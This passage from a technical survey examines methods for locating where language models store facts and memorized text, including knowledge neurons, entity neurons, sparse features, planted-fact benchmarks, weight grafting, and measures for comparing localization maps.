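where $P$ is the probability of the right answer. When only one neuron varies, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}_i) - P(0)$, or 0.946 in the example. This is exactly the probability lost by zeroing the neuron, so the formula as written amounts to ablating each neuron separately.

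Gradients are useful because they are faster than ablating neurons one at a time. BERT-base, the model that Dai and colleagues studied, has 36,864 MLP neurons. Scaling each neuron separately, with 20 steps and nine prompts, would take about 6.6 million runs per fact, but they report 13.3 seconds. They presumably scaled many neurons together, since a single backward pass gives the gradients for all of them. The scores then add up to the effect of zeroing the whole group, and a neuron's score can differ from the effect of zeroing it alone. This helps when two neurons are interchangeable, because scaling them together gives both a share of the effect that zeroing one at a time would miss.

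### Knowledge neurons

BERT reads text in both directions and fills in blanks. Dai and colleagues tested it on ParaRel, a dataset that expresses each relation in several ways. They used 34 relations and 27,738 facts, with an average of 8.63 wordings per relation. The procedure for one fact is:

1. Write prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" in several wordings.
2. For each prompt, score the MLP neurons at the position of the blank. Keep those that score more than 20% of the highest score.
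3. Keep only the neurons that enough of the prompts share. The required share starts at 70%, and is adjusted for each relation until its facts have two to five neurons on average.
4. Suppress the remaining neurons by setting them to zero, or amplify them by doubling their activations, and measure the probability of the answer.

The third step is meant to remove neurons that respond to the wording. It also fixes the number of neurons in advance, so the average of 4.13 per fact is not evidence that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons.

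Two facts shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons if they had the same relation and 0.09 if they had different relations. Suppressing the neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and amplifying them raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues chose neurons by their activation instead, suppressing or amplifying them changed the probability by less than 2%.

The effects on probability are weaker evidence than they look, because Dai and colleagues selected the neurons for their influence on that probability. A test on new text from web searches avoids this problem. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 when the text mentioned the subject and the answer was blanked out, compared with 0.019 when the text was chosen only for mentioning the subject and a random word was blanked out. But the two sets of texts are missing different kinds of words, so a neuron that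 responds whenever the missing word is a capital city would also pass this test.

### The same method applied to grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues make the most useful objection in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024). They applied the procedure to grammar, using sentences such as "Carl cures those horses", where the model must choose between "those" and "that". In BERT they found one neuron for "these" and "those" and another for "this" and "that". Zeroing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "multiple" and "several", which were not used in the search.

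Both neurons were in the top layers, as were the neurons for facts. Niu and colleagues found that zeroing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less probable, a word that tends to precede plural nouns but is not grammatically plural. Zeroing neurons flipped at most 5.2% of the model's grammatical choices. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns" and not knowledge.

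Whether such patterns count as knowledge matters little for localization, because weights that supply "Dublin" are a storage site either way. The low number of flips is also unsurprising, since a 29% drop would lower an answer's probability from 0.60 to 0.43, which would often still leave it the most likely one. But the low number does suggest that a handful of neurons don't hold the whole fact. The overlap in layers is a more serious problem, because we learn little about where facts in particular are stored from a method that points to the top layers for both grammar and facts.

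Causal tracing does somewhat better on this comparison. Niu and colleagues traced grammatical agreement in GPT-2 XL and did not find the usual pattern of early MLP effects and late attention effects. For subject-verb agreement, the MLP effect was strongest in layers 30 to 35. When they averaged over facts, the usual pattern still appeared, along with a weaker MLP effect at the late site, but many individual facts departed from this pattern.

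### Top layers in BERT, middle layers in GPT

Facts were located in the top layers of BERT but the middle layers of GPT, and this difference could come from the model, the method or the prompt. The model alone is an unlikely explanation, because models that read only from left to right can also have grammar neurons in late layers. Niu and colleagues found that most of those in LLaMA 2 7B were in the last three of its 32 layers, and that GPT-2 had many in its last few layers and a cluster in its first. The same comparison is still needed for facts.

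The token position probably matters most. Dai and colleagues scored neurons only at the blank, which corresponds roughly to the final token of a GPT prompt. Causal tracing also finds a late peak at the final token, but its early MLP peak is at the last subject token. Their search could not have found that early peak even if BERT had one.

The scoring may push the result further towards the top layers, because late neurons can affect the answer directly, while an early neuron's effect depends on later layers. The paraphrase filter could also remove early neurons, since Geva, Schuster and colleagues found in their study of keys that many of them detect shallow patterns in the wording.

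A researcher could settle much of this by computing integrated gradients at every token of a GPT prompt. This takes little extra work because the backward pass already provides the gradients at all positions. If high-scoring neurons appear in the middle layers at the last subject token and in late layers at the final token, the two methods' results are compatible. If the late neurons still dominate at every position, the results conflict for the same model and prompt.

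### Neurons that follow the wording

The paraphrase filter assumes that different prompts for the same fact use the same neurons. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this in GPT-2, LLaMA 2 7B and LLaMA 3 8B. They found a set of neurons for each wording and calculated

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons that appear in more than one set}}{\text{neurons that appear in any set}}$$

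For example, if three wordings give the sets {A, B, C}, {A, D, E} and {F, G}, only A appears more than once, so the score is 1/7, or 0.14.

In LLaMA 3, three versions of the scoring method all classed 77% of facts as inconsistent. The figures for GPT-2 and LLaMA 2 were 42% and 55%. These exact percentages depend on a threshold. The inconsistent facts in LLaMA 3 had an average score of about 0.03, and even the facts classed as consistent averaged below 0.2.

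Chen and colleagues erased the neurons identified for one wording of a fact in LLaMA 3. The effect barely carried over to other wordings of inconsistent facts, which had a generalization score of 0.04, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts. Erasing the neurons for all wordings raised the score for inconsistent facts to 0.40 but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons are associated with the query rather than the fact, which they call query localization.

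This fits the format-specific components that Elhelo and colleagues found, but there are two reasons for caution. The three scoring methods are all based on integrated gradients, so they could agree because they share an error. The result may also depend on the token position. In GPT-style models, two prompts that begin with "The Space Needle" have the same activations at those tokens and can differ only at later ones. A fair test would compute consistency separately for the subject's tokens and the final token. If consistency were low only at the final token, the model could still keep the fact in one shared store and read it through different neurons.

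Chen and colleagues also weakened attention to the tokens that received the most attention. This lowered the activations of the neurons for the current wording but hardly changed those of neurons for other wordings. They interpret this to mean that attention selects which neurons to use rather than storing facts. However, the activations would also fall if attention were bringing the fact itself to those neurons, so the experiment doesn't show where the fact came from.

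### Sparse features instead of neurons

The low consistency may be partly due to using neurons as the unit of analysis. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *The Knowledge Microscope*, argue that features found with sparse autoencoders work better. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations by combining a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary.

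They used existing autoencoders for Gemma-2 2B and 9B. To remove a feature, they encoded an activation, set the feature to zero, and put the reconstructed activation back into the model. Removing the most active features of the residual stream after the MLP lowered the answer's probability by about 85%, roughly 1.9 times the effect of zeroing knowledge neurons. Removing only the most active one lowered it by about 60%. Unlike neurons, features tied to five chosen relations stayed nearly inactive on facts about other relations.

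The comparison favours features in two ways. First, an autoencoder's reconstruction is imperfect, so inserting it can lower the answer's probability even if no feature has been removed. A control that reconstructs the activation with every feature intact would measure this effect. Second, the residual stream contains the output of every earlier layer, while a neuron belongs to one MLP. Comparing neurons with features of the MLP activations is fairer, and removing those features still lowered the probability by about 77%, while removing neurons lowered it by about 45%.

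Features may therefore be better units for describing how a model represents facts. But in this test their activity was specific to relations, not to individual facts, and finding where a fact is stored would still require finding the weights that write each feature.

### Neurons for a single entity

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* takes a different approach and looks for neurons that respond to an entity whatever the question. It uses prompts about different attributes, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and records the MLP activations at the last token of the name. After standardizing each activation $z$ against 399 generic prompts, it scores every neuron in the model by

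$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. The neuron with the highest score responds strongly and consistently to the name. Answer probabilities play no part in the ranking.

For 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in layers 0 to 5 out of 28. The score may favour these layers, though. Early in the model, attention has mixed in little information from the words before the name, so activations at the name would vary little between prompts whether or not the neuron is related to facts. The study also used only two prompts per entity, which makes a low standard deviation more likely by chance. Running the same search on invented names would show how much of the concentration in early layers comes from the score.

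The interventions are better evidence. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's neuron by −3 reduced a normalized measure of recall about him from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 entities, 131 neurons passed a test for this kind of selective effect. This doesn't quite show that the neurons are necessary, because reversing an activation pushes the model away from the entity, which is more disruptive than removing the neuron's contribution. Setting the activation to zero would be a cleaner test of necessity.

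To test whether a neuron is sufficient, the researchers replaced the name in a question with "X", set the state at "X" to an average over many entities, and then activated the neuron. They used 109 questions that the model had answered correctly with the real name, counting an answer as correct if its first token was among the top five predictions. With the entity's own neuron activated, the model answered 63.3% correctly, compared with 1.8% with another entity's neuron or none. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity from nine values, so the 63.3% is probably optimistic, but the gap is far too large for this choice alone to explain.

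The neuron seems to encode the entity's identity more than any one fact about it. One neuron came up for most misspellings of Obama's name, another for both "FBI" and its full form, and another for Paris in several languages. Some neurons may also respond to part of a name, since "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". If a neuron only identifies Obama, later weights may still have to supply his wife's name, so finding the neuron doesn't settle where that fact is stored.

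The results hold up well after instruction tuning, with 190 of the 200 entities keeping exactly the same top neuron. Other models are less convincing:

| Model | Neurons that passed the suppression test | Of those, neurons that passed the activation test |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The top neurons in these four models were also more spread out and often deeper. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also harmed recall of facts about the control entity. Qwen3-8B's top neurons were concentrated in early layers, like Qwen2.5's, but the effects were weaker. Treating entity neurons as a general mechanism would be premature, especially since Google DeepMind found in Pythia 2.8B that different facts about Michael Jordan mostly relied on different neurons.

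However, the study adds to the dispute over early attention in Qwen models. Choe and colleagues locate facts in early attention, but the study found that single neurons in the early MLPs of Qwen2.5-7B can steer recall about an entity. Even if attention contributes, these MLPs do more than pass its output along.

### Memorized paragraphs

Gradients can also be calculated for a model's weights. Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024), in *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, did this for passages that GPT-Neo 125M recites word for word. They gave the model the first 50 tokens of passages from its training data and found 442 passages for which it reproduced the next 50 tokens exactly. They compared these with 12,422 passages for which it got at most the first 10 of those 50 tokens right.

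For each weight matrix, they took the largest absolute gradient of the loss on the continuation. They report that memorized passages have relatively more gradient in the lower layers, although one of their captions has this reversed. They got a more specific result from a combined objective that makes memorized passages less likely while keeping the model's predictions on other passages unchanged. Its gradients were largest in the value matrix of one attention head in layer 1 (of 12, counting from 0). This head mainly attends to rare words.

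The recitation can depend on such words too. In one passage, replacing the word "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation, spoiled 45 of the 50 tokens that followed. A model should still recall that the Space Needle is in Seattle when most of the surrounding text is changed. A head that finds distinctive words would help a model recognize a particular passage, so it makes sense that verbatim recall would depend on early attention more than factual recall does. But the evidence for paragraphs comes from one very small model, and the study's own patching experiments pointed to other components.

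Weight gradients, unlike neurons' integrated gradients, show where a small change to the weights would alter the output most, which is evidence about where to intervene. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed memorized passages at least as well as updating all of them, while updating a random 0.1% didn't work. The model could still store most of the passage in other weights.

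### How independent these methods are of causal tracing

None of these methods needs a causal trace to choose its layers, and none corrupts the subject with noise. They differ more in how they score components:

| Method | Tokens examined | Scores by the answer's probability? | Overlap with the usual tracing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons (Dai and colleagues) | The blank only | Yes | Related facts |
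| Neurons for each wording (Chen and colleagues, 2024) | Those in the query | Yes | Related facts |
| Sparse features (Chen and colleagues, 2025) | Those in the query | For the ablation test, not for selecting features | Related facts |
| Entity neurons (*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*) | Last token of the name | For the interventions, not for the ranking | None |
| Weight gradients (Stoehr and colleagues) | All | Yes, through the loss on the continuation | None |

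The overlap in facts arises because Meng and colleagues drew on ParaRel when they built CounterFact. The entity-neuron ranking is the most independent of causal tracing, and in Qwen2.5-7B it also points to early MLPs at the end of the subject's name. This supports the importance of that region, though the score may favour early layers. It doesn't confirm that the region stores the facts, because the ranking is designed to find neurons that recognize the entity.

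Gradients could provide a more independent check if researchers computed them for something other than the answer's probability. For example, they could train a probe to decode the city at the last subject token, then calculate integrated gradients of the probe's score with respect to neurons in earlier layers. The highest-scoring neurons would be those that help write "Seattle" into the subject's state, even if a backup elsewhere in the model hides their effect on the final answer.

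## Testing the methods on facts planted in known weights

Nobody can check whether the maps described so far are right, because nobody knows which weights pretraining used to store "Seattle". Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) point out in *LACUNA* that using one localization method to judge another only measures how well they agree, and both could be wrong. Some researchers therefore choose a subset of a model's weights, train new information into only those weights, and check whether a localization method identifies them.

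### Sentences planted in random neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023) ran this test in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* They used 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, and models whose training data is older than that. For each sentence, they start with a fresh copy of the model and do the following:

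1. Pick 0.1% or 1% of the MLP value vectors at random, across all layers.
2. Train only those vectors on the sentence until the model has memorized it and can continue it from its first token.
3. Score every MLP neuron with the method under test and keep the same top percentage in each layer.
4. Calculate recall, the share of the trained neurons that the method found.

In GPT-2 XL, 0.1% of the neurons is about 307. A method that selects 307 neurons, 146 of them correctly, has a recall of 48%, while random guessing would find less than one on average.

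They compared five methods. Zero-out removes one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. Integrated gradients is the scoring method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. Activations ranks neurons by the size of their output. The other two, Slimming and Hard Concrete, come from research on shrinking networks. Both freeze the weights and learn a mask over all the neurons at once, to find a small set that still lets the model recite the sentence. Hard Concrete also pushes each mask value towards 0 or 1.

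Chang and colleagues also ran a deletion benchmark on passages that the models had memorized in pretraining, 505 for each of two Pythia models and 105 for GPT-2 XL. No one knows which neurons store these passages, so they tested each method by switching off the neurons it picked for a passage. If the method picked well, the model should no longer reproduce that passage but should still reproduce the others.

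| Method | Recall, GPT-2 XL | Recall, Pythia 6.9B | Accuracy lost on the target passage, Pythia 6.9B | Accuracy lost on other passages, Pythia 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 47.5% | 46.4% | 57.7 points | 14.7 points |
| Slimming | 35.4% | 48.5% | 48.7 points | 11.3 points |
| Zero-out | 14.3% | not run | not run | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 13.8% | 29.3% | 32.3 points | 4.9 points |
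| Activations | 7.5% | 34.0% | 26.8 points | 8.1 points |
| Random choice | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |

The recall columns give results when 0.1% of the vectors were trained and each method named 0.1% of the neurons. The deletion columns give results after switching off 0.5% of the neurons.

All five methods do far better than chance, so their scores contain information about where the sentence was planted. But integrated gradients missed about 86% of the trained neurons in GPT-2 XL and 71% in Pythia 6.9B. Chang and colleagues think the two mask-learning methods do better because they consider many neurons together. That fits the result for Zero-out, since the effect of removing one neuron poorly predicts the effect of removing hundreds.

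Both benchmarks put the mask-learning methods ahead. They don't agree on every comparison, though Chang and colleagues report that they rank the methods in the same order. In both Pythia models, with 0.1% of vectors trained, Activations found more of the planted neurons than integrated gradients did, but integrated gradients was better at deletion.

Integrated gradients also seems the most selective method in the table, partly because it deletes less. When Chang and colleagues used Hard Concrete to switch off only 0.1% of Pythia 6.9B's neurons, the target passage lost 29.2 points and the others 3.8, which is about as selective as integrated gradients at 0.5%. In Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients kept its advantage even at a similar level of forgetting. Every method did some damage to other passages. For example, removing the neurons for one postal address also made the model worse at reciting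 other addresses. The methods may be imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related passages, and the deletion benchmark can't distinguish these explanations.

The benchmark's answer key can also be wrong. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the trained vectors may contribute nothing. For instance, a chosen neuron that stays inactive throughout the sentence gets no gradient and can't store any of it, but the benchmark still penalizes a method for leaving that neuron out. Even a perfect method may therefore fall short of perfect recall.

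The benchmark's bigger limitation as a check on causal tracing is that it hardly tests whether a method can find the right layer. The planted neurons are spread evenly over the layers, and each method must select an equal share from every layer. When Chang and colleagues removed this requirement, recall was lower overall.

The benchmark also tests recitation, not factual recall. Chang and colleagues distinguish the two because a model that knows a fact should be able to produce it in many contexts and wordings. A method could be good at finding the neurons behind one exact sentence and still fail to find those behind a fact such as the Space Needle's location.

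### Personal details planted in scattered weights

Boglioni and colleagues studied a case closer to factual knowledge. They trained two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, on text about 1,200 invented people. The text described each person in several styles, such as encyclopedia articles and forum posts, and included questions and answers about details like their email address and city of birth.

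They divided the people into six groups and gave each group its own random 5% of the weights, leaving out the embeddings, the normalization layers and the last two layers. Text about a person could change only the weights of that person's group. The training data also included billions of tokens of ordinary text, which could change any weight. The models' scores on general benchmarks barely changed. A classifier for detecting the chosen weights from their statistical distribution did only slightly better than guessing, so a localization method can't easily find them just by looking for unusual values.

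Boglioni and colleagues built this to evaluate unlearning, the removal of specific information from a trained model. They measured whether each unlearning method changed the right weights. Their score is the probability that a randomly chosen weight from the answer key ranks above a randomly chosen weight outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515, while a method given the answer key scored 0.915.

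One of the three, AlphaEdit, changes early-to-middle MLP layers because earlier work based on causal tracing recommended them. Its poor score is weak evidence about tracing, because Boglioni and colleagues did not run causal tracing on their models. They had also spread the planted weights at random through the network, so no range of layers could have been the right answer. The other methods may also have made the model stop giving an email address without touching the weights that store it, since unlearning only has to change the output.

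### How to test tracing and probes this way

Neither study tested causal tracing or probes. Testing those methods would require planting facts in a few neighbouring layers, because both usually produce maps of layers and token positions.

A researcher could invent several hundred towers, assign each one a city at random, and check that the original model does no better than chance at naming the cities. They would then train two copies on these facts, changing only the MLPs of layers 4 to 6 in one and only those of layers 14 to 16 in the other. The training text should include several wordings of each fact, so that the model doesn't just memorize a sentence. Someone who doesn't know which copy is which would then run each localization method on both.

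If the causal tracing peak at the last subject token moves with the planted layers, that would be good evidence that causal tracing can locate where a fact is stored. If the peak stays in the early layers for both copies, it probably reflects how the model identifies the tower, since the second copy's early weights contain nothing about the tower's city.

Random assignment would help with the probes too, because the tower's name gives no clue to its city. A probe tested on unseen towers should stay near chance until the planted layers. Probing only the last subject token could miss the city, however, because the model might use layers 14 to 16 at the final token of the prompt instead. The city might then never become decodable at the tower's name.

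### Grafting weights from a fine-tuned model

Dynamic weight grafting gives up some control over where the facts go in exchange for more natural training. Nief and colleagues fine-tune all of a model's weights, so they don't know in advance which ones will store the new facts. But whatever the model learned must be in the difference between its weights before and after training. A mask $\gamma_c(t)$ chooses which version of each weight matrix to run at each token:

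$$\tilde{\theta}_c(t) = \begin{cases} \theta_c^{\text{pre}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 0 \\ \theta_c^{\text{ft}} & \text{if } \gamma_c(t) = 1 \end{cases}$$

Here $c$ is one weight matrix and $t$ is the token position. In the prompt "Brad Pitt starred in a movie with", a researcher could set the mask to 1 for every matrix at "Brad" and "Pitt" and to 0 everywhere else. The model would then process the name with its new weights and the rest with its old ones. The new weights can still affect later tokens through the attention keys and values computed at the name.

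Grafting leaves the residual stream in place and changes the computation applied to it, which avoids the overwriting that makes activation patching hard to interpret. Patching the state at "with" in an early layer may erase the information attention uses to determine what to fetch from the actor's name, while patching it in a late layer may erase what attention has already fetched.

The experiments used GPT-2 XL, Pythia 2.8B, Gemma 1.1 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Each of the three datasets contains 1,000 synthetic sets of film facts, written in ten templates to make about 10,000 training examples. One dataset pairs real actors in invented films, another invents both, and the third shuffles real actors among real films, which overwrites facts the model may already have memorized. The results were similar for all three datasets. An answer counted as correct if the right name was among the model's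 five most likely next tokens.

| Where the fine-tuned weights are active | Result |
|---|---|
| First actor's name | Recovers part of the performance in some cases, with the strongest effect in GPT-2 XL |
| Final token | Recovers part of the performance, much more in Gemma and Llama than in GPT-2 XL and Pythia |
| Both | Close to the fully fine-tuned model in all four models |
| Everywhere except those two | Near zero in all four models |
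| Everywhere except the final token | Near zero in three models, but much better in GPT-2 XL |

Nief and colleagues conclude that there are two routes to the answer: enrichment at the actor's name and late recall at the final token.

The top-five criterion makes each route look stronger than it would in normal use. Of five randomly chosen outputs from Gemma with only the final token grafted, four had the right name in the top five, but only one had it first. In another case, Gemma gave "John" a probability of 0.90 and the right name 0.008, which still counted as correct. With 1,000 facts in the dataset, getting the right name into the top five is good evidence that the weights at the final token contain information about it, but weaker evidence that this route would be enough by itself.

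### Where late recall happens

Fine-tuning teaches a model both the facts and how to answer questions of this form. If a graft at the final token helps, either could be the reason. To separate them, Nief and colleagues used the reversal curse, the finding that a model trained on "A starred with B" usually can't answer when asked about B.

They trained a task model on sentences that always put the two actors in the same order, and a relation model on sentences with both orders. Then they tested both models on the order the task model had not seen. Both models had learned what such sentences look like, but only the relation model had learned to give the answer in this direction.

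They next grafted parts of the relation model into the task model at the final token. In Gemma and Llama, grafting only the MLPs and the attention output matrices in the last quarter of the layers (about four layers in models of this size) recovered most of the performance. Leaving out the attention output matrix, which writes the combined result of the heads into the residual stream, noticeably reduced accuracy, while the other attention matrices made little difference.

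In another experiment, with three models, Nief and colleagues grafted components onto the original model, which had learned neither the task nor the facts. Late recall then also needed the task model's attention at the actor's name and the final token. They conclude that attention learns the form of the task and that the late MLPs and output matrices retrieve the particular co-star.

This conclusion is plausible, but the comparison is imperfect because the task model had already seen every pair of actors in the other order. The graft shows only which weights let a model answer in the new direction, and those weights may not contain everything the model learned about the pair.

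These results differ somewhat from those of Geva and colleagues, who found that disabling attention harmed recall more than disabling MLPs. Nief and colleagues argue that removing a mechanism is a different test from replacing it. A model may need attention to bring information about the actor to the final token even if the weights that map that information to a co-star are in the MLPs.

### How this compares with the early site

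Grafting partly supports the causal tracing map. The subject's name matters in both, and the enrichment route is strongest in GPT-2 XL, where Meng and colleagues first reported the early site. Late recall is weak in that model. But the grafts at the actor's name replaced every layer, so they confirm that those tokens matter but don't show that the early-to-middle MLPs store the fact.

The conflict is greater in Gemma and Llama, where late recall is strong. Meng and colleagues explain the late tracing peak in GPT-2 XL as attention copying the answer from the subject. The grafting results show that late weights can also retrieve a fact that nothing has written into the subject's state. Testing whether this explains any late peak in Gemma or Llama would require tracing the same fine-tuned models on the same film facts.

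### Training that confines memorization

One way to know better where a model stores facts is to control where it stores them throughout training. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in 2024, does this by masking gradients so that particular data changes only particular weights. Boglioni and colleagues used a version of it to plant facts about their invented people.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) tried a stricter version in *Memorization Sinks*. They divided the MLP neurons of a small model into memorization neurons, which were changed only by text that appeared repeatedly in the training data, and general neurons, which were changed only by all other text. The model performed clearly worse on new text than a normally trained one. Removing the memorization neurons also harmed its general ability more as training went on. Ghosal and colleagues attribute this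 to co-adaptation, meaning that the general neurons had come to depend on the memorization neurons they learned alongside.

Their alternative trains a set of shared neurons on all data and gives each repeated sequence some extra neurons, called memorization sinks, that are active only when the model trains on that sequence. Training on other text keeps partly erasing what the shared neurons have memorized about a sequence. The sinks are protected from this, so the memorized content tends to build up there.

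They trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters this way. Switching off the sinks closed more than half of the gap in loss between repeated and unseen sequences, and the models did as well on new text as normally trained ones. The method also tolerated errors in up to 10% of the labels that identify the sequences.

Ghosal and colleagues designed the sinks to make memorized text easier to remove, but researchers could also use them to test localization methods, by hiding the labels and checking whether a method finds the right sinks for a sequence. The labels would be incomplete, because the remaining gap suggests that the shared neurons also memorize some of the text. Strict gradient masking gives more exact labels but makes the model less normal. In either case, researchers would still need to repeat the work with facts in varied wordings, since these experiments used whole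 sequences.

### Whether planted facts resemble pretrained ones

The main doubt about all these experiments is that a model may store planted facts differently from facts it learns in pretraining.

Ghosal and colleagues compared two kinds of repeated text in small models trained in the normal way. Some models saw 100 ordinary children's stories 128 times each, and others saw 100 stories with random strings of tokens attached. Removing the neurons identified by integrated gradients erased the random strings with little other damage, but this was much less effective on the ordinary stories. They argue that a model memorizes natural text partly with the same components it uses for language in general. A benchmark that plants strange or isolated text could therefore make localization look easier than it is.

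Random planting also ignores where training would normally store information. In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models had memorized in pretraining. They used saved checkpoints to estimate how much each layer contributed to changes in the loss on a passage. The lower layers were the most involved in both memorizing and forgetting. Intervening on a small set of influential parameters, mostly in lower attention and MLP layers, removed the memorization from the final model. The study covered passages rather than facts, and the true storage locations are not known, but its results suggest that spreading planted weights evenly over the layers is unrealistic.

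How much a model can do with only one of the two routes also depends on how it was fine-tuned. When Nief and colleagues lowered the learning rate to a tenth and mixed in other text, each route became weaker on its own. The same happened when they fine-tuned Gemma on 20 Wikipedia articles about recent films, with five rephrasings of each. Grafting at both positions still recovered nearly all of the performance in the film experiment, so the importance of the two positions seems fairly robust.

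Planting facts during pretraining would avoid the problems of fine-tuning. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) did this in *Hubble*, a set of models with 1 billion or 8 billion parameters. They inserted invented biographies into the pretraining data, each a randomly assigned number of times from 0 to 256. They did not control where the models stored the biographies, so Hubble provides no known locations against which to check a localization method.

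A researcher could still check a localization method for false positives by running it on questions about people whose biographies appeared 256 times in the training data and people whose biographies never appeared. If the method finds an equally clear storage site for both groups, it must be responding to something other than a stored fact, such as the form of the name or the wording of the question.

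Given these doubts, a failure on planted facts is more informative than a success. If a method can't find a fact in the only weights that changed, its map of pretrained facts would be hard to trust, unless the planted case was harder for a specific reason. A method that succeeds can find one kind of storage, but it could still miss facts that are spread over many layers or entangled with the model's general use of language. Chang and colleagues have published the code for both of their benchmarks, so testing a new method on planted sentences takes relatively little work.

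## Comparing the maps that different methods give

Causal tracing gives a score for each token position and range of layers, probes give an accuracy for each layer, and integrated gradients give a score for each neuron. A researcher has to convert these maps to a common unit before checking whether they agree. Changing either the unit or the measure of agreement can reverse the answer, so it is best to choose both before looking at any results.

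### A procedure

1. Choose one model and one set of facts that it recalls, and use the same prompts for every method.
2. Run each method on each fact and save the scores at the finest resolution the method allows.
3. Convert the maps to the coarsest unit among them, such as the MLPs of ten neighbouring layers at the last subject token.
4. For each fact, calculate the rank correlation between the two maps, the overlap of their top sites and the distance between their peaks.
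5. Calculate the same numbers for maps of different facts, to see how much agreement arises by chance, and for repeated runs of one method, to see how much agreement is possible.
6. Average over the facts and report the spread.

Agreement between two methods has to be calculated for each fact before averaging. Suppose that causal tracing places half of the facts in layer 5 and the other half in layer 15, and that a second method swaps the two halves. The average maps are identical, although the methods disagree by ten layers about every fact. *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024), which compares ways of explaining automatic text summaries, calculates agreement for each article and then averages the results.

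A simple way to convert neuron scores to layer scores is to add up their absolute values in each layer. If the scores kept their signs, a neuron that raises the answer's probability would cancel one that lowers it. Single-layer scores can be averaged over a window of ten layers, but they can't be recovered from a windowed map.

Probe accuracy needs more than a change of unit, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers wrote. The table below takes part of the invented probe results from the section on probes and adds invented tracing scores:

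| | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe accuracy | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Gain over the previous layer | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Tracing score of the layer's MLP | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The tracing scores have a correlation of 1.00 with the gain but −0.67 with the accuracy, so comparing them with the accuracy alone would suggest a serious conflict. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) reports this kind of pattern in transformers trained on synthetic comparison and sorting tasks. In models that answered without intermediate steps, the causal effects were concentrated in layers 1 to 7 and faded in deeper layers, where the answer was easier to decode.

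Probes can also produce a map for each fact. For an athlete outside the training set, the researcher measures the log-probability that the probe gives to the right sport at each layer, then records how much it rises from one layer to the next.

### Measures of agreement

Let $n$ be the number of sites, $d_i$ the difference between the ranks of site $i$ in maps $A$ and $B$, and $T_k$ the set of a map's $k$ highest-scoring sites. If there are no ties,

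$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}, \qquad \text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(A) \cap T_k(B)|}{k}$$

The peak distance is the number of layers between the two maps' top sites. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) uses rank correlation and top-$k$ overlap to compare explanations of a model's predictions, and both measures work just as well for layers. Overlap depends heavily on $k$ and always equals 1 when $k$ equals the number of sites. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) also gives a stricter version of overlap, which counts a shared site only if it has the same rank in both maps.

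Rank correlation is the most common choice, and it can be misleading when scores change smoothly from layer to layer. Take two maps of an eight-layer model, with 8 as the highest rank:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Map B | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Difference | 1 | 2 | 1 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

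The squared differences add up to 14, so $\rho = 1 - 84/504 = 0.83$. Yet map A peaks in layer 3 and map B in layer 4, and they share only one of their top two layers, an overlap of 0.5, or 0 under the stricter version. Two random pairs of layers out of eight would share at least one layer 46% of the time.

Most of the correlation comes from layers 6 to 8, where both maps decline. Without those layers, $\rho$ falls to 0.30. Nearly any two methods will agree that the last layers matter little at the subject's tokens, so including them raises the correlation without testing anything in dispute. The remaining difference of one layer out of eight corresponds to about four layers out of 32, which is compatible with a claim about "early-to-middle MLPs" but far too imprecise for an editing method that changes a single layer.

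Overlapping windows make the problem worse. Suppose that in a 32-layer model one method locates a fact only in layer 10 and another locates it only in layer 14. Their single-layer maps correlate at −0.03. If both methods instead use ten-layer windows, ten windows contain layer 10, ten contain layer 14, and six contain both. The correlation rises to 0.42, although the sites are still four layers apart. Windows also make noise look smooth. If the single-layer scores were independent random numbers, the averages of neighbouring ten-layer windows would correlate at 0.9 because they share nine layers.

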